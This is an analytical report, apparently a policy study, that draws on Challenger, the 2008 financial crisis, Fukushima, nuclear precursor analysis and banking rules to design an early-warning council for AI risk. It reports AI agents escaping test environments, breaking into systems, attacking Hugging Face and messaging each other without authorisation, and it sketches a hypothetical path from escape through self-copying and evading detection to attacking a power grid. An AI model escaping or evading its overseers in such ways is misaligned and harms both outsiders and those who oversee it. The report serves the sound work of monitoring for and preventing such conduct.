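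In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". The designers had expected that hot gas would not erode the O-rings at all. When erosion appeared, engineers cut pieces out of test rings and found that a damaged ring could still seal, so they began to accept some erosion. Each safe return seemed to confirm the new standard. In 1984 they calculated that a ring might lose at most 0.090 inches, and they had tested one missing 0.095. In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum in their latest prediction. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal ban on flying until the problem was under control, but Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row.

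The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan disagrees. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says the engineers' analysis and the successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. *System Effects* adds that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so O-ring erosion did not stand out then as it does now. Even Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. Vaughan's account fits most of the evidence better than Feynman's, though it gives less weight to schedule pressure. Mulloy acknowledged saying something to the effect that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April.

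The disagreement affects the remedy. A penalty might deter people who gamble knowing the odds, but people who sincerely believe they have dealt with a fault need someone outside the group to ask why their standard has changed.

NASA later also changed its standards by changing what it counted. In 1990 the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell estimated that faulty heat-shield tiles gave each shuttle flight about a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. She had paid particular attention to tiles that were badly glued but still attached. According to her *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, NASA thought the estimate too high, and its contractor counted only tiles that had fallen off in flight. There had been one in 68 flights, so the calculated risk dropped to one in 3,000, although the shuttle was no safer. Two more tiles then came off, and the estimate returned to about one in 1,000.

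### The financial crisis had several audiences

By the mid-2000s American lenders had given mortgages to huge numbers of people who could repay only if house prices kept rising, and banks around the world held investments built from those loans. Around 2000 Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into banks' mortgage-lending affiliates. Greenspan opposed this, and Gramlich did not press it with the full board. In September 2004 the FBI warned publicly of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud. But after the missed warning of 9/11, it had moved many of its criminal investigators to counterterrorism, which left it less able to act on the fraud.

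In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a gathering of central bankers that financial managers had strong incentives to take risks that rarely went wrong but could be ruinous when they did. He warned that banks might stop lending to one another and cause a full-blown crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided.

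The Federal Reserve was best placed to act on the bad loans. Congress gave it the power to restrict abusive mortgages from any lender in 1994, but the Fed did not adopt broad rules until July 2008. Greenspan trusted lenders to protect themselves from losses. Tighter rules would also have immediately denied mortgages to families, to prevent a crash whose timing nobody could predict. Since 1991, American law had required regulators to intervene as a bank's capital fell, but it had no similar requirement for when reckless loans increased.

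The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable, and cited the Federal Reserve's failure to set mortgage standards as a prime example of why. Four of its ten members dissented. Three of them argued that the majority blamed American regulation too much, since European countries with different rules had also suffered housing bubbles and bank failures.

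Part of the failure came before the decision. In March 2007 Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". He knew that the loans were going bad, but he and other regulators could not see which institutions would take the losses, because many of the relevant contracts were private. Rajan had described how a crisis could spread, but he had not named a firm or a date. Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest support for a body that pools information, provided that body can make private companies hand it over.

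### Fukushima's operator had done the calculation

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power that kept its reactors cool. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, a figure it raised to 6.1 metres in 2009. The tsunami reached about 14 metres. The main reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level, with vital seawater pumps at about 4 metres.

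TEPCO's own engineers had produced an even higher estimate in 2008, calculating that waves could reach 15.7 metres at the site if a great earthquake struck the nearby part of the ocean trench. Government seismologists had considered such an earthquake possible since 2002. In the summer of 2008, TEPCO executive Sakae Muto decided to have a civil engineering society study the question before the company built new defences. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

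The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known enough to act without that number. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that TEPCO and NISA had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO was delaying countermeasures but gave it no specific instructions. The inquiry called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. NISA lacked expertise and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It once told operators they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

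TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. It used the uncertainty of the tsunami forecasts as a reason to wait. The inquiry said that sound managers take precautions against a danger they cannot rule out, even before scientists have settled the details. This is close to Easterly's principle.

Japanese courts have been less sure that TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the disaster. In 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal of two former executives, after lower courts found the 2002 assessment too unreliable to oblige them to stop the plant. In 2022 the same court ruled that the government did not owe residents compensation, partly because the real tsunami was larger than the forecast one and flooded the site from a wider front, so a wall built to TEPCO's estimate would probably not have kept the water out. But these cases concerned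 criminal guilt and liability, and a company can be imprudent without committing a crime.

Cheaper precautions than a giant wall were also available, such as watertight doors and backup generators on higher ground. Further down the coast, the operator of the Tokai Daini plant raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was unfinished when the tsunami came. Flooding disabled one emergency generator, but two others kept running and the reactor stayed cool.

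### What a list of disasters leaves out

Easterly's list, like most accounts of 9/11, starts from disasters, so it can't show how often such warnings turn out to be right. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they studied only the flights with damaged O-rings. To judge the Challenger warning fairly, someone would also have to count the objections engineers raised before flights that went well. There may have been many, since a NASA official testified that the argument on the eve of the launch was much like earlier ones about whether a shuttle was ready to fly.

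Before Challenger launched, Rockwell, which built the shuttle, also warned that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly. Some people feared that the main engines would draw in ice during lift-off, but the engines did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. Similarly, some of the economists who foresaw trouble in 2005 expected it to start with a collapse of the dollar, which did not happen.

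The list also leaves out successes. Paté-Cornell and a student found that maintenance errors on a popular airliner occasionally let the flaps drop on one side in flight. This had never caused an accident, but the airline changed its procedures. Nobody can identify a crash that the change may have prevented.

The three cases also leave out disasters that arrive without a warning. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released a program that disabled about a tenth of the early internet within a day. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) classes this as a failure of detection, because nobody had thought such an event plausible enough to watch for. Anyone who studies only ignored warnings will see failures to act, and may underrate the need to look for new dangers. The three cases show how a good warning can fail, but they are weaker evidence of which step fails most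 often.

### Which case is most like an AI developer?

Challenger is the closest match for a frontier developer judging its own near misses. OpenAI caught its agents misusing a shared server in June and again in July, and it did not halt its cyber tests for long either time. NASA had also found faults, devised fixes and carried on. In both organisations, the people who decided whether a fault was tolerable worked for the programme that a long pause would have delayed.

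Two details of the shuttle's history could help a developer avoid the same drift. Lund discovered that the burden of proof had reversed without anyone deciding that it should. A developer could settle beforehand whether staff must show that a test is dangerous to stop it, or that it is safe to continue. Paté-Cornell preferred counting weak tiles to counting lost ones. A developer could likewise count every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment, including the failures, because a company that counts only successful escapes will look safe until the first one.

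The comparison with Challenger is weaker when it comes to the danger itself. NASA's engineers knew how a failed seal could destroy a shuttle and could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch. There is no agreed measure of how close a misbehaving AI agent came to causing a catastrophe. Unlike an O-ring, an agent also learns, so if it gets away with breaking a rule in training, it may become more likely to break it again.

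However, NASA had only 24 flights to learn from, while an AI developer can run thousands of tests and so has much less excuse for leaving the uneventful ones out of the comparison.

Outsiders also bear more of the risk from AI than they did from Challenger. Challenger killed its own crew, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, just as the residents near Fukushima had no say in TEPCO's defences. A government office that relies on developers for both information and technical expertise could end up in a similar position to NISA.

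## Can weak signals be combined into a sound judgement?

Weak signals can add up to strong evidence if they are largely independent and somebody knows roughly how common the danger is. For AI, nobody knows well how independent the signals are or how common the danger is. Methods from nuclear power, medicine and intelligence analysis can still help a council avoid some bad mistakes. However, one technique that intelligence agencies widely recommend did no better in experiments than letting people work in their own way.

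### How weak signals add up

Bayesian updating revises a probability as evidence arrives. It starts with a prior probability, which is how likely the danger seemed before the new evidence. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the danger is real than if it is not. A signal with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability, because it is equally likely either way.

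Weak signals are easiest to combine using odds. Suppose a council thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model will attack outside systems whenever it can't finish a task, which is odds of 1 to 49. Five signals then arrive, each twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each signal doubles the odds, so the five together raise them to 32 to 49, a probability of about 39.5 per cent. If five offices had each received one signal and not shared it, each would have put the probability at about 4 per cent, and this difference is the best argument for pooling reports.

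However, multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent. That is, if the council already knew whether the danger was real, seeing one signal would not help it predict the others. If the five signals share causes and provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds rise only to 4 to 49, or about 7.5 per cent, even though the council has the same five reports.

AI incidents can share a cause. If two developers hire the same contractor to build their tests, one mistake can produce incidents at both. Anthropic attributed its first three break-ins to misconfigured test environments, so they may count for little more than one signal. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so they count as far fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence. Incidents can also come to light together. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI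 had disclosed an attack, and a cluster of discoveries can be mistaken for a rise in misbehaviour.

How much a shared cause matters depends on what the council wants to know. Five escapes through one faulty network reveal little about other developers' networks, but they may still show how readily that developer's agents overstep their limits. Similar behaviour in unrelated tests at several companies would be much stronger evidence about agents in general. It might still have a common cause in how companies train their models, but that would be worrying in itself, because the same flaw could appear in many products at once.

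A council therefore needs to trace each report to its origin. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) notes that significant evidence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of a biological weapons programme. Documents that repeated his claims would have added no evidence for them, however many there were.

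The council also needs to hear about signals that did not appear. Suppose it had looked for ten signs, each with a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the danger were real and a 25 per cent chance if it were not, and five appeared. Each absent sign multiplies the odds of danger by two-thirds, so the five absent signs together lower the probability from 39.5 per cent, based only on the signs that appeared, to about 8 per cent. Incident reports omit this kind of evidence, such as when an agent could have broken out of its test but did not.

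Even with perfect reporting, people who agree about every signal can disagree about the danger because they have different priors. Five independent signals of this strength would raise a sceptic's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.2 to 6 per cent, and a worried colleague's from 10 to 78 per cent. Much of the public argument about AI risk is probably a disagreement of this kind. More incidents would eventually bring the two estimates together, but a warning system is supposed to work before then.

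Paté-Cornell recommends Bayesian reasoning for rare dangers because it doesn't need a large statistical record and requires analysts to state how reliable each signal is and how much the signals depend on one another. She conceded in 2004 that intelligence agencies had no tradition of working this way. Many of the numbers would be guesses, but writing them down lets colleagues challenge them.

### How many alarms would be real?

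Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s from work on radar. A radar operator sees echoes of varying strength and has to decide how strong one must be before he reports an aircraft. His hit rate is the share of real aircraft he reports. His false-alarm rate is the share of harmless echoes, such as those from birds, that he reports as aircraft. Because a faint aircraft can look like a large flock of birds, reporting weaker echoes raises both rates.

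A council faces the same problem, made harder because real dangers are rare. Suppose one meets weekly for ten years, or 520 weeks, and faces a real danger in only one of them. It has an 80 per cent chance of catching the danger and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. Even with these seemingly respectable error rates, it would raise about 26 false alarms in the 519 quiet weeks, and only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be real.

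The table shows what happens if this council changes how much evidence it demands while the quality of its evidence stays the same. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in both quiet and dangerous weeks.

| Evidence the council demands | Chance of catching the danger | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | False alarms in ten years | Share of alarms that are real |
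|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 50% | 0.6% | 3 | 13% |
| A moderate amount | 80% | 5% | 26 | 3% |
| A little | 93% | 16% | 82 | 1% |

The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a real danger from AI would probably last more than a week and give the council several chances to notice it. An alarm that is 3 per cent likely to be real is also informative, because it raises the estimated chance of danger roughly sixteenfold from the average week's 0.2 per cent or so. Whether 3 per cent is enough to act on depends on the downsides of acting and the harm it might prevent.

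If each alarm were followed by a further check with the same error rates and fresh evidence, false alarms would fall to about one in the decade, and about a third of the confirmed alarms would be real. But the council's chance of catching the danger would drop from 80 to 64 per cent. The check has to be a new test, because a second person reading the same transcripts is likely to make the same mistake. Easterly's official could order this kind of testing.

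The threshold for issuing a warning should also depend on how people will react. Paté-Cornell gives the example of a smoke alarm, which people switch off if it sounds too often. She argues that a warning system should use a threshold at which people will still respond and have time to act. Error rates alone aren't enough to determine that level, because it depends on recipients' experience with earlier alarms.

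### Near misses in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have long estimated how close near misses came to disaster. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the fault in time. Eighteen months later, a stuck valve and the same misunderstanding led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

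The first event was an accident precursor, an event that could form part of a chain leading to an accident. In 1978 a review group urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to analyse such events systematically, and the commission set up a programme to do so in summer 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how the programme works. Analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault, such as losing outside electricity, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. When a real event occurs, they mark the parts that failed and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

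Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power. There is a one-in-100 chance that its emergency generators won't start and, if they don't, a one-in-100 chance that staff won't restore power in time. The risk of damage to the reactor core is then one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but people can use the same method to work out how many more things had to go wrong in an AI near miss, which is the question they disagree about.

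*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how the commission screens events at nuclear plants for accident precursors. For a plant running with a faulty safety system, the cut-off is an added risk of one in a million. Plants sent in 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 at an initial screening and examined the other 24, of which nine proved to be precursors. An inspection found a tenth, which the plant had not reported. Of the 74 precursors found over ten years, two accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Counting incidents, as most people do with AI, would have given all 74 equal weight.

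It is harder to show that the programme has made reactors safer. Its analysts went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated that severe core damage would occur about 2.3 times in every 1,000 years of reactor operation. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about one-fourteenth of that. Sattison attributes the drop to better equipment and added protections, many of which the commission had required after Three Mile Island. But he warns against reading long-run trends into the results, because the analysts repeatedly changed their criteria and models. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996) reviewed the programme and judged it useful, but favoured improving its methods further.

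The programme also had gaps that an AI council should expect. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information. They did not finish analysing the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. An earlier annual report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the plant's condition that year as the most recent precursor with a risk of one in 1,000 or more. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, wishes people could find precursors before they have "precursed" a disaster, and counts Davis-Besse among those that everyone recognised afterwards.

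### What the shuttle's debris maps revealed

Paté-Cornell's study of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles shows that combining records can reveal a pattern that no single record could. NASA had mapped where debris struck the shuttle on each of its first 33 flights. When she and a student overlaid the maps, they saw a cluster of damage under the right wing. They traced it to insulating foam coming loose from the external tank where a fuel line joined it.

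They also worked out which tiles mattered most, based on how likely each was to come off and what lay underneath it. About 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the risk. In December 1990 she warned NASA about both the foam and the poorly glued tiles. NASA used her map to decide which tiles to inspect first, and it raised the pay of the tile technicians, who had been leaving for better-paid jobs. But it did not develop an effective way to test the glue without damaging the tile, and it gave astronauts no means of repairing the heat shield in orbit.

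In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its left wing during launch. The foam had struck a reinforced panel on the wing's edge, a part she had generally not studied, so her analysis had identified the source of the danger but had not predicted the accident. The day after the crash, NASA asked her for a copy of the report because it had lost its own.

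### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative test is designed to detect a small change that persists. The statistician E. S. Page published a well-known version in 1954 to check the quality of factory output. A developer could use the same test to track its AI agents.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer runs the same 10,000 agent tasks every week and normally sees about ten attempted escapes. Each week it subtracts 12 from the count, to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that never drops below zero. It investigates if the total reaches 15. Over six weeks the counts are 14, 13, 15, 14, 16 and 15. No single count is remarkable, since even 16 or more would occur by chance about one week in 20. But the total climbs from 2 to 3, 6, 8, 12 and 15, so the developer investigates in the sixth week.

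Harold Shipman, a British family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998. David Spiegelhalter and other statisticians later applied a cumulative test to his patients' death records and found that it could have raised the alarm in the mid-1980s. But when researchers tried out a monitoring system on other family doctors, it flagged one whose figures looked even worse than Shipman's. He worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes and made a point of letting his patients die at home instead of in hospital. The system had correctly detected an unusual pattern, but someone had to investigate to find out that it was harmless.

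The main difficulty with AI is keeping conditions constant. When a developer introduces a new model, writes harder tasks or improves its monitoring, the count changes for reasons unrelated to danger. Running a fixed set of tests alongside the changing ones would help, as long as the models don't learn to recognise the fixed set. The choice of what to count also matters. A cumulative test of the overall rate of unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents would have missed the rise in serious ones.

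### Do structured techniques help?

Intelligence agencies try to improve their analysts' judgement with structured techniques, and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is among the best known. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. Analysts draw a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. Then they add up only the inconsistencies, and the explanation with the fewest is supposed to be the most likely.

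Because ACH ignores supporting evidence, it can rank an explanation that fits four clues perfectly but strongly conflicts with a fifth below one that fits almost nothing but conflicts only mildly with a single clue. ACH also has no step for considering how likely each explanation was beforehand. Dhami et al. (2019) note that it therefore departs from Bayesian reasoning when the prior probabilities are far from equal. This is normal for a warning system, where "nothing serious is happening" is usually much more likely than the alternatives.

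Karvetski and Mandel, with a colleague, had already tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. They trained half of them in the technique and left the rest to work as they liked. The analysts had to estimate the probability that a man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues about him. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 154 per cent among the untrained analysts and 177 per cent among those who used ACH. The ACH group was much better at judging which clues were useful, but its estimates were slightly less accurate, a difference that could have been due to chance.

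In a 2020 experiment by Karvetski and Mandel, 227 Canadian graduates used evidence of uncertain reliability to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Those who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better on any test of consistent reasoning than those who didn't. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence, and the ACH group also tended to treat uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side.

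Another experiment they describe is especially relevant to AI incidents. Participants who used ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. The same error raises the estimate from 7.5 per cent to 39.5 per cent.

Despite these results, ACH might still help a real council by making it list explanations it would otherwise ignore, and the table leaves a record that others can criticise. The experiments used artificial puzzles, and the researchers supplied the possible answers. Most of the untrained British analysts also drew up a similar table on their own, so that experiment partly compared ACH with another structured method. Still, the agencies adopted ACH without good evidence that it worked, and the later evidence gives a council little reason to use its scores as probabilities.

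Training in probability looks more promising. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study in which Mandel asked intelligence analysts to give probabilities for two possible answers and then choose between them. Only 53 per cent consistently chose the answer they had rated more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83 per cent did.

### Pooling forecasts

Simple arithmetic also improved the 50 British analysts' estimates. When the researchers adjusted each person's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, the average error fell by 35 per cent. Averaging the whole group's adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining two or three people's answers, so a council would not need a large panel. Part of the improvement, though, arose because averages are less extreme than individual answers. Averaging random numbers reduced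 the error in much the same way, but only averaging the real analysts' answers improved the ranking of the four tribes.

The best evidence that pooling forecasts works comes from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so well that the agency dropped the rival teams after two years. The project gave people short training in probability, put some of them in teams, and gave more weight to forecasters with good records. Its most accurate members, whom it called superforecasters, stayed accurate from year to year. Claims that such crowds beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information are more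 controversial, partly because a fair comparison is hard to make.

Tournament questions usually had clear answers within a year or so, which allowed forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Questions about AI disasters don't provide that feedback. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median expert put it at 3 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. A good general record also did not guarantee good forecasts about AI. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9 per cent, but AI reached it in July 2025.

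Pooled forecasts are therefore more useful to a council for narrow questions with a deadline, such as whether another developer will report an escape of the same kind within three months. The council would learn from the answers which members forecast well, and each answer would also be evidence about the larger danger.

### The trouble with a good story

Asking for the most dangerous plausible story, as Easterly does in the Oman Observer, is a sensible remedy for failures of imagination, because none of the methods above can assign a probability to a danger nobody has thought of. A story also helps analysts decide what to look for next. A scenario of suicide hijackings, for example, could have led them to watch for unusual students at flight schools.

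A good story can seem more likely than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second. But the second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

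Some critics have argued that the students understood "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. That is a fair objection to the Linda question, but it doesn't explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which is closer to a council's work. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although its scenario required an extra event. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

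A detailed AI scenario has the same appeal, because each added detail makes it easier to picture, but each detail also makes it less likely to happen exactly as told. Suppose a scenario requires an agent to escape its test, copy itself to an outside server, avoid detection and then attack a power grid. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario would have only a 24 per cent chance of happening.

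A long list of scenarios can also mislead a council. When the British analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their probabilities added up to roughly 100 per cent. The total was far above 100 per cent when they judged the four tribes separately. A council that discusses six frightening scenarios one at a time could easily give them a combined probability that makes no sense.

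Easterly already proposes setting out the evidence against each scenario and the main gaps in knowledge, which should help. The council could also separate inventing scenarios from estimating their chances, ideally by giving the two jobs to different people. The estimators would start with the broad event, such as any serious attack by an escaped agent, before considering particular versions of it. They would include "nothing serious is happening" as an option and make the chances add up to 100 per cent. They could also ask how many out of 100 similar situations would end badly, since Tversky and Kahneman found that people made the conjunction mistake much less often when they thought in numbers of cases.

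### What is missing for AI

Sattison lists what a precursor programme needs, and nuclear power had much of it from the start. American law already required plants to report safety failures in a standard format. The commission had inspectors at every plant and could impose severe penalties, so he describes compliance as "virtually absolute". The table compares this with AI.

| What the methods need | Nuclear power | AI in 2026 |
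|---|---|---|
| Reports of nearly all relevant events | Required by law and checked by inspectors | Mostly voluntary for near misses |
| The number of chances for something to go wrong | Known from operating hours and safety tests | Rarely published |
| Agreed chains of events leading to disaster | Event trees for reactor designs, later for individual plants | None |
| Definitions that stay the same | Changed several times, which made trends hard to read | First federal definition of a control incident came in October |
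| Experience of real disasters | Very limited | None |

Existing figures for AI depend heavily on the definitions used. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in for every 47,000 test runs, while the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised action in about one run in 12. These rates differ by a factor of almost 4,000, but both could be right because they describe different behaviour in different tests. A council that wanted a base rate would have no good way to choose between them.

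Incomplete reporting is a more manageable problem. Paté-Cornell and her colleagues used anonymous reports from Australian anaesthetists to estimate the risks of surgery. They had 80 reports of a patient's breathing tube disconnecting from the machine. They allowed for doctors reporting only about one case in ten, and estimated a rate of about seven disconnections per 10,000 operations. AI analysts could make a similar correction if developers published how many runs they had done and outside auditors checked a sample of those runs for unreported incidents.

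The agreed chains of events will be harder to produce. Engineers know which systems have to fail before a reactor melts down, but nobody can list all the ways an AI agent might cause a disaster. A partial list would still be useful. Sattison points out that if a worrying event doesn't fit any of the analysts' event trees, the trees may be inadequate. Similarly, an AI incident that fitted none of the council's scenarios would be a reason to add a new scenario.

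Developers could measure some likelihood ratios by training a model to have a known bad habit, then checking how often their tests catch it and how often the same tests raise a false alarm about a normal model. Anthropic tried part of this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had less access to the model than the others. Because the teams knew there was something to find, the exercise did not measure false alarms. A planted habit may also be easier to find than one a model has picked up by accident, so the real hit rate could be lower.

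## In other fields, what makes authorities act on a warning?

Authorities act most reliably when the law requires a response once a measurement crosses a threshold, but such measurements tend to change late. Experts using their judgement can warn much earlier, though governments can ignore their warnings. American bank regulators, a European board that watches for financial crises, and the World Health Organization (WHO) have each dealt with this trade-off differently.

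| | US prompt corrective action | European Systemic Risk Board | WHO emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A bank's capital falls below a fixed level | The board judges that a risk threatens the financial system | The director-general, advised by experts, judges that an event fits a legal definition |
| What the recipient must do | Take steps set out in law, up to closing the bank | Follow the recommendation or explain why not | Nothing new, because the recommendations are only advice |
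| What happened in practice | Regulators followed the rules, but nearly half the banks failed | Authorities mostly complied, often slowly | Many governments did little for weeks |

### Banking's automatic rules

In the 1980s, American regulators often saw that a bank was in trouble but let it carry on. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied 72 cases for its 1991 report *Bank Supervision* and found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with bankers, including some who knew about a problem and had not fixed its cause.

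In December 1991 Congress removed much of that discretion. Under a system called prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks by their capital and must respond more severely as it falls. Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. It absorbs losses that would otherwise fall on depositors or on the fund that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs to insure them.

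Regulators compare total capital and core capital (mostly shareholders' money) with the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily. They also compare core capital with the bank's assets without adjusting for risk. These are the levels that applied during the 2008 crisis, some of which regulators have since raised:

| Category | Total capital, risk-adjusted | Core capital, risk-adjusted | Core capital, unadjusted | What the law compels |
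|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Regulators must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or new management |
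| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank moves to a lower capital category if it falls short on even one ratio. A bank with ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 per cent is undercapitalised, even though the first two are adequate.

The rules had no serious test until 2008, because few banks were failing. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined the 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 were open and out of trouble. The remaining 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, the outcome Congress wanted.

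Among failed banks that went through the process, the median loss to the fund was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without triggering the rules. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

In their *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve concluded that regulators had generally applied the capital rules as the law required. The inspectors general thought this had limited regulators' earlier leniency and helped stop nearly insolvent banks from gambling on a recovery. But by the time the rules applied to a bank, there was usually little of it left to save.

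### Why the triggers came late

When borrowers stop paying, a bank's capital doesn't fall until the bank recognises that the loans have lost value, and a bank in difficulty has reasons to delay that. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up about 3.2 per cent of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1 per cent at similar healthy banks. Yet only 16 banks in the country were undercapitalised then. Many banks later deteriorated too fast for the rules to help, and nearly half of those that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. GAO had called capital a lagging indicator in its 1991 report, and Congress built the law around capital that same year.

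The US Government Accountability Office looked at 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5 per cent of them on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time between listing and failure was 631 days. But in a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure.

The 1991 law also let regulators act on poor management and risky lending before capital fell, but it didn't require them to. The inspectors general found that regulators rarely used this power. One agency used it on 21 institutions, and the others preferred tools they considered more flexible. In the same crisis, then, the same regulators applied the compulsory part of the law and largely neglected the optional part. This is good evidence that compulsion changes what officials do, although it doesn't show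 that they would have chosen the right banks if the law had forced them to act sooner. The inspectors general also noted that regulators find it hard to restrain a bank while its risky business is still making money.

The failure figures leave out some of the benefits. Banks often hold more capital than they need to stay well above the thresholds, and nobody can count the failures this prevents. Federal regulators also told GAO that the law helped state regulators close failing banks, often despite strong pressure to keep them open.

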